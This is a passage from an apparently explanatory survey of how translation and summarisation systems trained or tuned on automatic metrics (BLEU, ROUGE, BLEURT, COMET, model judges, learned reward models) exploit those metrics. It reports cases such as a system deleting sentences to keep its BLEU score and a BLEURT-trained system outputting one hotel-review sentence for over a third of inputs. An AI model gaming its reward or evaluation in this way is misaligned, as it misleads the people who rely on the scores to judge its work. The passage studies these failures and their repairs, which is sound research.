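The first two lines cross where −2 + 4w = −3 + 6w, which gives w = 0.5, and the last two cross at w = 1. The first and third cross at about 0.86, but the second line is above both of them there, so the winner doesn't change. All values of w between 0.5 and 1 are therefore equally good. If the winner for a second sentence changed at 0.8, there would be four intervals to check instead of three.

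The example also shows how a fault in the metric causes a fault in the system. Only the third candidate conveys everything in the reference. It has as many matching runs as the second, but it is wordier, so the matches make up a smaller share of its text and its precision is lower. The search therefore rejects the weights that would have ranked it first.

The last step of the procedure matters because the lists contain only a tiny fraction of the possible translations. If every listed candidate is too short, the search may set the word bonus far too high. Translating again with that bonus produces candidates that are too long, and the next search can use them to lower the bonus.

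Och tuned a translation system to several metrics in turn and found that it generally scored best on a metric when it had been tuned to that metric. Och expected better metrics to lead directly to better translations, but warned that tuning could exploit a metric's weaknesses and raise the score without improving the translations.

The method spread quickly. By Neubig and Watanabe's count, 80 per cent of the systems entered in the main annual translation competition in 2011 used it, and 63 per cent still did in 2014. BLEU was usually both the target and the measure of success. An analysis of 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020, reported by the translation industry news site Slator, found that 98.8 per cent gave BLEU scores and 74.3 per cent used no other automatic metric.

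Tuning can also fail simply by fitting the development sentences too closely. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) describes a system for translating between English and Pnar, a language of north-east India, with 14 weights and only 300 development sentences. Tuning to BLEU on those sentences lowered BLEU on the test set by 2.50 points in one direction and 3.23 in the other, and made the translations too long. This differs from exploiting a metric because the score fell on new text.

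### Did the choice of metric matter?

By 2010 several metrics had correlated better with human judgement than BLEU. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, counting the move of a whole phrase as one edit. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and its standard settings weight recall much more heavily than precision. If better metrics make better systems, tuning to these metrics should have produced better translations.

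Cer and colleagues tested this on translation from Chinese and Arabic into English. They tuned the same system to BLEU, TER, METEOR and several variants, then scored each result on the other metrics. Systems did best on the family of metrics they were tuned to, as Och had found, but not always on the exact version. A Chinese-to-English system tuned to a version of BLEU that matches runs of up to three words scored about 0.7 points higher on ordinary BLEU than the one tuned to ordinary BLEU. Systems tuned to BLEU also scored fairly well on the other metrics, but those tuned to TER did badly on METEOR, and vice versa.

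They then paid online workers to compare translations of 200 sentences from pairs of systems. Most of the differences were small. Of the 25 comparisons that Cer and colleagues list, three were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one:

| Source language | Preferred system | Other system | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Tuned to a variant of METEOR | Tuned to TERp, an extension of TER | 60.0% |
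| Chinese | Tuned to BLEU | Tuned to TERp | 57.5% |
| Arabic | Tuned to BLEU | Tuned to the same variant of METEOR | 62.0% |

The METEOR variant in the table had been fitted to human rankings of translations, but for Arabic it was clearly a worse tuning target than BLEU. Tuning to another metric, which was fitted to human judgements and used a table of paraphrases, took 393 hours, compared with about 24 for BLEU. The resulting translations were no better than those from tuning to the simpler TERp. Cer and colleagues concluded that tuning a system to a metric that correlates better with human judgement does not guarantee better translations.

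TER differs from an older metric, word error rate, mainly in counting the move of a phrase as one edit, which improves its correlation with human judgement. But systems tuned to one or the other produced translations of almost the same quality. Cer and colleagues suspect that their system had no features that would let it use the extra information about word order. If so, a metric can capture differences in translation quality that the system being trained cannot act on.

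He and Way (2009), in *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training*, found that an English-to-French system scored higher on BLEU when they tuned it to METEOR than when they tuned it to BLEU itself (25.11, a gain of 0.82 points). The METEOR weights also gave a higher BLEU score on the development sentences, so the search for the highest BLEU score had missed them, and overfitting cannot explain the result. He and Way attribute this to using BLEU with a single reference text, where small changes in wording can shift the score sharply and make good weights hard to find. In a Chinese-to-English test with several references per sentence, tuning to BLEU gave the best BLEU score.

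Their experiments also revealed biases in the other metrics. If the reference is "The house is small", "The house" gets a better TER score than "That is a small house", because adding two missing words takes fewer edits than rearranging the sentence. Few systems would produce "The house" by accident, so this bias does little harm when TER is used only for evaluation. But tuning to TER made the Chinese-to-English translations 23 per cent shorter than the references, while tuning to METEOR made them 21 per cent longer.

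He and Way tuned to BLEU but ruled out changes that worsened TER. For French to English, this raised BLEU by 0.92 points over the best result from any single metric, with output of nearly the right length. The method did not help when there were multiple references. They collected no human judgements, so the experiments show that the choice of metric changed the translations, but not that readers would have preferred the results.

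The clearest evidence in favour of better metrics came from Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011), in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*. They tuned a system to TESLA-M, a metric that matches n-grams as BLEU does but recognises synonyms, gives recall more weight, and gives less weight to runs that contain words such as "the" and "of". Twelve judges ranked translations of 200 sentences:

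| Source language | Preferred tuning to TESLA-M | Preferred tuning to BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 52.1% | 29.1% |
| Spanish | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| German | 36.9% | 28.1% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. All three differences were statistically significant, although the judges of the German translations agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance. Tuning to TESLA-M lowered BLEU by between 2 and 4 points, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have rejected the better systems.

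The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both teams tuned to TER and found no advantage over BLEU. Liu and colleagues did not tune to METEOR, and Cer and colleagues did not test TESLA-M. The number of references may also matter. Liu and colleagues had one per sentence, a setting in which He and Way found BLEU to be a poor guide, while Cer and colleagues had several.

These results support the argument only in part. In one careful comparison, a better metric did produce better translations, but correlation with human judgement was a poor predictor of which metric would do so. In the 2010 competition, TESLA-M's correlation with human rankings of systems translating into English was 0.93, only slightly above METEOR's 0.92 and BLEU's 0.89. In 2016, Neubig and Watanabe still found few results showing that tuning to any metric other than BLEU consistently improved human ratings.

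### Is BLEU hard to exploit?

*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* offers an explanation for BLEU's success as a training target. A learned metric has thousands or millions of parameters, and a system trained on it can learn to produce odd outputs that the metric scores highly. BLEU has almost no parameters, and to score well, an output must contain phrases that a human translator used and be about the right length. The survey describes BLEU as fairly robust to exploitation, citing Cer and colleagues' results.

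But BLEU's simple formula has loopholes. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008), in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, describe several that they met while building real systems. The most important comes from the brevity penalty, which depends on the total length of all the translations. Suppose a test has ten sentences, each with a 20-word reference. A system can output nothing for one of them and avoid any penalty by writing a total of 200 words across the other nine. The empty translation doesn't lower precision either, because it contains no n-grams that could fail to match.

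Chiang and colleagues allowed a Chinese-to-English system to delete whole sentences and tuned it to BLEU. It deleted 8.6 per cent of the test input but scored 39.1 BLEU, not significantly different from the 39.3 of the system that translated everything. When they allowed it to delete single words instead, BLEU rose to 40.1 but METEOR fell. Some Chinese words have no English counterpart, so deleting them can be right. But the system also translated a sentence about urban construction in Qinghai attracting foreign investment as "become new foreign investment hotspot", omitting both the construction and the place.

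Another loophole appeared in translating a mixture of Arabic news articles and weblogs. Separate systems for the two kinds of text outscored a single mixed system by 3.2 points on news and 0.5 on weblogs, but the mixed system scored 1.1 points higher on the combined test. Its translations were too long for the news articles, which were easier, and too short for the weblogs, which were harder, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the total length.

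Chiang and colleagues fixed the formula by counting each translated sentence's length only up to the length of its reference. In the ten-sentence example, the nine long translations would then count for only 180 words, and the penalty would reduce the score by about 10 per cent. After they retrained the system on the repaired metric, it deleted no sentences from the test set. The separate systems for news and weblogs now also came out ahead on the combined test.

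The same paper shows a risk of choosing metrics by their correlation with human judgement. Chiang and colleagues designed a second metric with adjustable penalties for added and missing words. The setting that correlated best with human judgement (0.789, compared with 0.716 for a sensible setting) gave a bonus for every spurious word, so a system trained on it could have raised its score without limit by adding words. They suggest that the correlation test did not reveal this flaw because it included too few systems, and they recommend adding some deliberately bad ones, with very short or very long translations.

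BLEU may therefore have seemed robust partly because the optimisation was weak. Minimum error rate training adjusted only a dozen or so weights in a system whose phrases came from human translations. The system had little freedom to produce strange text unless developers added an option such as deleting words.

### Reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE

Neural systems gave the optimiser far more freedom because they write a translation or summary one token at a time, and training can adjust all of their millions of parameters. Developers first trained them to predict the next token of human-written references. Some then used reinforcement learning with a word-overlap metric as the reward, hoping to close the gap between predicting single tokens and writing a good text.

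In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Yonghui Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a translation system on a score related to BLEU, because BLEU itself works badly on single sentences. For English to French, this raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues gave three possible explanations: they had rated only 500 sentences, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. The experiment doesn't show which of these explain the result, but it does show that a BLEU gain of this size was not good evidence of better translations, even though the neural system did much better than Google's older phrase-based one on both BLEU and human ratings.

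The results for summaries were more dramatic. Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network to summarise news articles in three ways, and people rated 100 of the summaries from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE as the reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
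| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken-off sentences. Combining ROUGE with token prediction on human-written summaries gave a lower ROUGE score, but human raters rated its summaries higher than those from either objective alone. Token prediction presumably kept the text fluent, which ROUGE hardly measures. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI later compared ROUGE with a reward learned from human preferences and found that ROUGE was the worse target.

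*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) found that using BLEU as a reward to train translation systems brought only limited improvement even in BLEU itself, as earlier studies had also found. Training on a learned metric, however, raised that metric's score substantially.

Leshem Choshen and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the reward caused even the small gains. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, they point out that the model learns from translations it samples itself, which are mostly ones it already gives a high probability. Good translations with a low probability are seldom sampled, so training has little chance to make them more likely. Training can also concentrate probability on the translations that were already most likely, and this alone might improve the output. To test this, they replaced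 the reward with a constant, so that good and bad translations were rewarded equally. BLEU rose by about as much as it did with the real reward.

Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They tested a wider range of settings, including systems that had to adapt to a new kind of text. The results depended on how widely the model explored alternatives and how the rewards were scaled, and sharper peaks in the model's probabilities could not explain all of the improvement. A constant reward may therefore match a real one only where the model has little left to learn. A similar dispute arose later over random rewards in training models on mathematics.

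If Google's extra 0.81 BLEU points came mostly from sharper probabilities, as the objection suggests, the flat human ratings are weak evidence of what happens when a system really optimises BLEU. The summaries are harder to explain this way, because ROUGE rose by nearly three points while readability fell by more than a third, and adding next-token prediction to the same reward reversed the drop in readability.

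## Neural translation metrics that were trained on and then failed

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU give low scores to good paraphrases. From about 2020, researchers increasingly used learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. These metrics agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did. Developers soon used them to filter training data, choose among candidate translations and provide rewards during training, but some of them then failed much more severely than BLEU had.

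### How BLEURT and COMET learn from human ratings

Google's BLEURT and COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, both appeared in 2020. BLEURT starts from BERT and COMET from the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, two networks already trained on large amounts of text. These networks turn a sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Developers then train the network further on translations that people have rated. BLEURT takes a translation and a reference text as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence. If the raters gave a translation 0.8 and the network outputs 0.5, training moves its output towards 0.8.

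Learned metrics can therefore give credit for "panel" where the reference has "committee". They can also learn that some errors are worse than others. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* that BLEU gives every word the same weight, so leaving out "not" lowers a translation's score no more than leaving out "the". Human raters treat leaving out "not" as a far worse error, and a network trained on their ratings can learn to do the same.

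BLEU's formula shows what earns a high score, but nobody can work that out from a neural metric's millions of parameters. The ratings used to train the metric also cover only the kinds of translation that somebody had collected. The metric scores any other text too, but nothing in its training makes those scores accurate.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation system normally outputs a translation to which it gives a high probability. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, instead has the system produce many candidates and keeps the one that is most similar to the others according to a chosen metric. With candidates h, a set Y of sampled translations and a metric u, the winner is the h that maximises

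(1/|Y|) × Σ u(h, y), summed over every y in Y.

The sampled translations stand in for the reference text, which doesn't exist when the system is in use. If they are a fair sample of plausible translations, a candidate's average score against them estimates its score against an unknown human reference. Here is an example with four candidates and invented scores:

| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average |
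|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The committee will meet again on Monday morning | – | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 2. The panel will reconvene on Monday morning | 0.85 | – | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 3. The committee will meet on Monday | 0.80 | 0.70 | – | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 4. The committee has breakfast on Monday | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |

The first candidate wins even if the system gave the third a higher probability. The fourth loses because the other candidates don't share its mistranslation.

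*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which human raters preferred translations chosen with quality metrics, including *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag and colleagues, 2022). *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the Freitag study, scores rose on the metric used to choose translations but stagnated or fell on other metrics. A fall in BLEU therefore doesn't by itself show that MBR has made translations worse.

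Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can select translations with errors that the metric misses. Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich (2022) used MBR to study COMET and found that it was insensitive to differences in numbers and names, so a candidate with the wrong date could easily be chosen. MBR is also slow, because comparing 256 candidates with 256 sampled translations takes 65,536 runs of the metric for a single passage. Training a system on the metric takes more computation at first, but the finished system then translates at its normal speed.

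### Training on six metrics, one at a time

Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training. The system produces several candidate translations of a sentence, the metric scores each against the reference text, and training shifts probability towards the candidates with high scores. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the expected score is 0.65. Moving 0.1 of probability from the third candidate to the second raises the expected score to 0.70.

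Yan and colleagues built systems to translate between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They first trained each system in the usual way, to predict human translations token by token. They then continued with minimum risk training on one metric at a time, using 12 candidate translations per sentence.

The English-to-German system trained on BLEURT reached its highest BLEURT score when it had almost stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it output the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and friendly staff and contains a non-existent word meaning roughly "helphelpful". For another 386, it output the same text with one letter capitalised. It therefore gave nearly identical output for over a third of the test sentences, regardless of their content.

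BLEURT gave this text a high score against any reference. It scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a wish for everlasting sunshine. BARTScore uses the probability that a separate language model assigns to a text. The German-to-English system trained on it learned to write "Mallorca!" over and over.

The table gives the percentage change in each metric for English to German, from before minimum risk training to the point where the metric in the first column was highest. BERTScore compares a translation with the reference word by word using BERT's representations. UniTE, like COMET, is a learned metric based on XLM-RoBERTa. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the score became negative.

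| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +4 |
| BARTScore | −100 | −177 | +92 | −80 | −574 | −397 |
| BLEURT | −100 | −107 | −20 | +15 | −435 | −423 |
| COMET | −15 | −3 | −1 | +2 | +13 | +11 |
| UniTE | −32 | −12 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +19 |

BLEU did not improve, probably because the researchers had already used it to choose the starting checkpoint. The BLEURT row is a clear case of overoptimisation. Early in that run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT.

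The failure also depended on the target language. Training on BLEURT caused a similar collapse in English-to-Chinese translation, but in all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose and the other metrics held fairly steady. A developer who tested BLEURT as a training target only on translation into English would have missed the problem.

Training on COMET or UniTE did not cause a collapse in any translation direction, although it always lowered BLEU. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that these metrics may be more robust. The test was limited because the optimiser could learn only from the 12 candidates that a search for probable translations found for each sentence. In the English-to-German runs, COMET peaked after 550 training steps and BLEURT after 5,750. A method that explored more widely might have found a weakness in COMET too.

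### Why one sentence could fool BLEURT

Yan and colleagues suggest two causes: skewed training data and the design of the metric. The English-to-German system's training data contains many hotel reviews that praise the location and staff, so the system could easily start producing them. They believe BLEURT's training data had a related bias, because its ratings come from similar text and its developers added many artificial examples. BARTScore's design is a problem because the score is based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, and repetitive text is easy to predict. In a variant that measured only how well the reference could be predicted from the translation, certain endings could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

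The explanation of BARTScore is convincing, since repetition also lowers perplexity, but the one for BLEURT is less complete. Hotel reviews in the training data explain why the system produced this particular sentence, but not why BLEURT scores it highly against "123". Yan and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining BLEURT without the reviews. The result looks like the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because probably almost no rated translation resembled a hotel review paired with "123".

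MBR decoding would also select a sentence like this if the system produced it, because its average score would be high against any set of candidates. But an ordinary system would almost never produce a hotel review when translating a sentence about a committee, whereas training on the metric can make such outputs common.

### Repairing the training signal

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English-to-German system. The first mixed minimum risk training with ordinary token prediction on the human translations:

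loss = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (token prediction loss).

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the word-matching metrics held steady and the learned metrics rose. Training a model to reproduce human text one token at a time makes it unlikely to produce hotel reviews. Paulus and colleagues had used much the same method to make their ROUGE-trained summaries readable again.

The second repair was to train on two metrics together. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT prevented the collapse, and adding COMET also raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent. A text that exploits one metric may score badly on the other. Yan and colleagues checked for repeated output by measuring the entropy of the translations, which is highest when every test sentence gets a different one. For 3,003 sentences the maximum is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55 bits, and both combinations reached it. The system trained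 on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, about the same as if it had produced only 96 different translations, each equally often.

These results show that the collapse stopped, but they are weaker evidence that the translations improved, since nobody read and rated them. When BLEURT and COMET were combined, the COMET score that rose was part of the training target, and UniTE is closely related to COMET. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a flaw only when some other metric doesn't share it. They also found that metrics built on the same pretrained network tended to move together.

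### Metric interference

The same difficulty arises whenever developers evaluate a system with a metric they also used to build it. Pombal and colleagues call this metric interference. Normally a metric M scores a translation as M(x, h(x), r), where x is the source, h is the system and r is the reference. Under interference, h depends on M or on a related metric. M's scores are then no longer an independent test of the system, because using M to build it has already favored translations that M overrates.

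They compared two ways this happens. In the first, a metric filters training data. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million. The examples were either chosen at random or were those that scored highest on one of three learned metrics, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, which can all score a translation without a reference text. On each metric, the model trained on the data that metric had selected scored highest, so the scores could not show which metric was the best filter. But by most metrics, filtering helped. For English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi raised COMET from 76.8 to 79.3 and chrF, an overlap metric that counts shared runs of characters, from 24.4 to 26.6.

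In the second, a metric chooses among finished translations through MBR. Pombal and colleagues had Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, produce 20 candidates for each English passage, and compared the winners with the model's ordinary output:

| How the Chinese translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
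| MBR with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Here the metrics disagree, and even COMET and BLEURT scores each fell slightly when the other metric was used for selection, though both rose in the three other language directions tested. Filtering affects translations only indirectly, through what the model learns, whereas MBR applies the metric to every output.

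The fall in chrF may just mean that MBR finds good paraphrases. To see how much of COMET's rise was real, Pombal and colleagues compared it with the effect of replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that did not involve COMET. With the larger model, chrF and COMET moved in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of translations. When they used COMET to choose translations, the two metrics agreed on only about 63 per cent, and for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. According to an earlier study's conversion, a gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system about 95 per cent of the time. The distortion remained when the researchers replaced chrF with human ratings, using data from the 2024 translation competition.

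### Why a second metric is not enough

Researchers often try to avoid the problem by optimising one metric and reporting another. Pombal and colleagues found that this helps little when the two are related. Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than choosing with COMET did. Most learned metrics use similar networks and human ratings, so they tend to overrate the same translations.

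One system in the 2024 competition used COMET for MBR. Automatic metrics ranked it first in every language pair, but human judges did not. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduced the human comparisons between this system and its rivals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET, the compromised metric, scored 0.828. XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, which a careful researcher might have used instead, scored 0.820 to 0.822, and chrF scored only 0.596.

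Their own correction, MintAdjust, estimates what a translation's COMET score would have been without interference. It learns to predict COMET scores from scores on several other metrics, using translations from a system that did not use COMET. Suppose translations with certain scores on the other metrics usually score 85 on COMET. If a translation chosen by COMET has those same scores but a COMET score of 88, MintAdjust lowers the 88 to about 85.

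The gain over uncorrected COMET was tiny across all comparisons (0.8278 against 0.8277) and small in comparisons with the strongest rivals (0.685 against 0.678). One version, trained on all the other entrants and using only metrics that need a reference, reached 0.866. But it was the best of 18 versions tried on the same data, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new data. Pombal and colleagues concede that the other metrics MintAdjust relies on are also somewhat inflated.

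Soetedjo and colleagues, writing in September 2026, measured the effect of MBR more widely. They translated from English to German with a small model, chose among 256 candidates, and compared the winners with single sampled translations:

| Metric used to choose | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
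| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +4.9 |

They call this overfitting, but it is much milder than in the hotel reviews. Choosing translations with COMET improved every metric except BLEU, and it improved the metrics not used for choosing more than selection with any other metric did. The size of the COMET gain is misleading, since COMET rose 8 points while chrF rose half a point. MBR also looks good partly because it is compared with single random samples, which are often poor.

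Their remedy works on the table of scores that MBR produces, with one row per candidate and one column per sampled translation. They use singular value decomposition to split this table into patterns and keep only the strongest, on the theory that these reflect real agreement among the translations and the weak ones are noise. They report substantial gains across a range of metrics when MBR uses a neural metric to choose the translation, and less success with word-overlap metrics. The method should help against erratic scores, but probably not against a universal translation, because a sentence that scores highly against everything fills a whole row with high numbers, which is a strong pattern.

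### The 2025 translation competition

The most public failure came in 2025 at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition. The organisers evaluated 60 systems, 36 of them from competing teams (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They first ranked the systems automatically, then had people rate the 18 or so most promising in each of 16 language pairs.

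For most language pairs, the automatic ranking averaged five scores: XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi, and the ratings of two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The organisers hoped that different kinds of metric would make up for one another's faults. They adjusted each metric's scale before averaging, then rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got a score equal to the number of systems. They published the ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (August 2025), and warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output and that the human ranking would replace it.

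The system that led the automatic ranking came from the Chinese company Tencent. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain that they trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on the reward

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × (rating by the language model DeepSeek-V3).

After training the translation model on this reward, they used it again to train a second model, which selects from five of the first model's translations or combines them into a new one.

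The reward closely overlapped with the five scores in the ranking, though no part of it was identical to any of them. Kocmi and colleagues note that Tencent had trained on a larger version of the XCOMET model used in the ranking, and had prompted its judge with GEMBA, a set of instructions for rating translations that was also used for the ranking's two judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a second metric was little help in this situation.

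Tencent's system came first in the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, but the human results were very different. The table gives the ranks and the average human scores, out of 100, for eight translations from English. The human ranks include a professional translation as a competitor, and a range means that the raters' scores could not separate the systems.

| Target language | Tencent's automatic rank | Tencent's human rank | Tencent's human score | Best system's human score |
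|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

People rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the best system overall. It was in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, although its automatic rank was often 3 or 4. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Tencent's choice of reward may explain the difference. They saw similar drops in other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose their output.

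Tencent's mixed reward resembles the fix that worked for Yan and colleagues. It uses BLEU to tie the output to the reference's words and two other metrics as checks on each other. This seems to have prevented nonsense like the hotel-review example, since people gave the system good scores in most languages, but it did not make the automatic ranking reliable.

Zheng and colleagues took the high scores from the two model judges as a sign that the translations by Tencent's system matched human preferences. For Egyptian Arabic, the judges gave the system 75 and 76 out of 100 and the professional translation an average of 73, but people gave the professional translation 78.5 and Tencent's 3.2.

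The reward alone does not explain Tencent's low score in Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety that the task required. Human raters gave five systems scores below 3 and four systems, including Tencent's, scores between 3 and 4. The four systems with the best automatic ranks were all among these nine, while GPT-4.1, which people scored at 77.0, had an automatic rank of only 6.7. The metrics largely failed to detect the wrong variety, even though the instructions to the model judges named the target language. Training a system on similar metrics would therefore have done little to correct the error.

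Cohere's language model Command A allows a more direct comparison, because the competition included both the ordinary model and a version adapted with preference training and MBR. People rated both in eight language pairs. The adapted version had the better automatic rank in all eight and the higher human score in six, including a rise from 76.4 to 82.6 for English to Czech. For Egyptian Arabic, its automatic rank improved from 8.6 to 4.1 while its human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Optimisation of this kind can evidently help in most languages and do serious damage in another without the automatic ranking showing the damage.

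Tencent's system was also strong for its size. In the competition's category for openly released models with at most 20 billion parameters, it had the best human ratings in ten language pairs. It clearly beat GPT-4.1 in translation from English into Czech, Russian and Chinese. Zheng and colleagues do not report results for the same model before reinforcement learning, so how much the reward contributed is unknown. The human scores are consistent with a good system whose quality the metrics exaggerated.

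### The 2026 competition

For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that it would drop the preliminary automatic ranking it had used the year before to choose which systems people rated. People would instead rate every system except obviously broken ones.

The 2026 competition also tested the metrics themselves. In November, Tencent's translation team reproduced some of the results in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its newer models. The figures below show how closely each metric agreed with human ratings over eight language pairs, first for translations of the same passage and then for whole systems:

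| Metric | Single passages | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| BLEU (multilingual version) | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| XCOMET (largest version) | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

Learned metrics had replaced word overlap because they agreed better with human judgments, but by 2026 a count of shared characters agreed with those judgments slightly better than COMET did. Metric interference would produce this pattern if many entrants had optimised for COMET and related metrics, which would then overrate the systems optimised hardest for them. Another possible reason is that the 2026 task included long documents and extra instructions about style and terminology, and metrics trained on older, simpler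 translations may score the resulting translations inaccurately. The figures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Tencent now uses language models as judges for its main metric. In *Hy-MT3*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5 look for errors in each translation, and the report averages their scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself ranked first among all the models tested on this measure. A second measure in the same report, with an OpenAI model as the judge, ranked it fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gaps between the four were small, and the judges may favor different qualities, but DeepSeek's model supplied half of its own score on the first measure, which is another case of metric interference.

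## Human votes, model judges and rubrics for open-ended answers

Raters can compare a translation with its source text, but they have nothing similar for many chatbot answers. There is no answer key for a letter of condolence or advice about a persistent cough, and two excellent answers may share hardly any phrases. Developers score such answers using people's preferences, grades from other language models, and checklists of criteria, and they now use all three as rewards too.

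### Learning a reward from comparisons

An influential early example dealt with a modest task, summarising posts from the website Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people a post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. They collected about 65,000 such comparisons and trained a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers summary A to summary B depends only on the difference between the scores:

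P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person will choose A. Training uses the same logarithmic score as pretraining but applies it to these choices instead of to tokens, so the loss here is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, to train a language model to write high-scoring summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

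Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward model with ROUGE as a target. They used best-of-n sampling to optimise each metric by increasing amounts and asked people to judge the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they optimised for ROUGE than when they optimised for the reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's preferences in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the imitating models, but in only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the model trained on human feedback. The reward models still matched people's preferences in 62 per cent of those comparisons.

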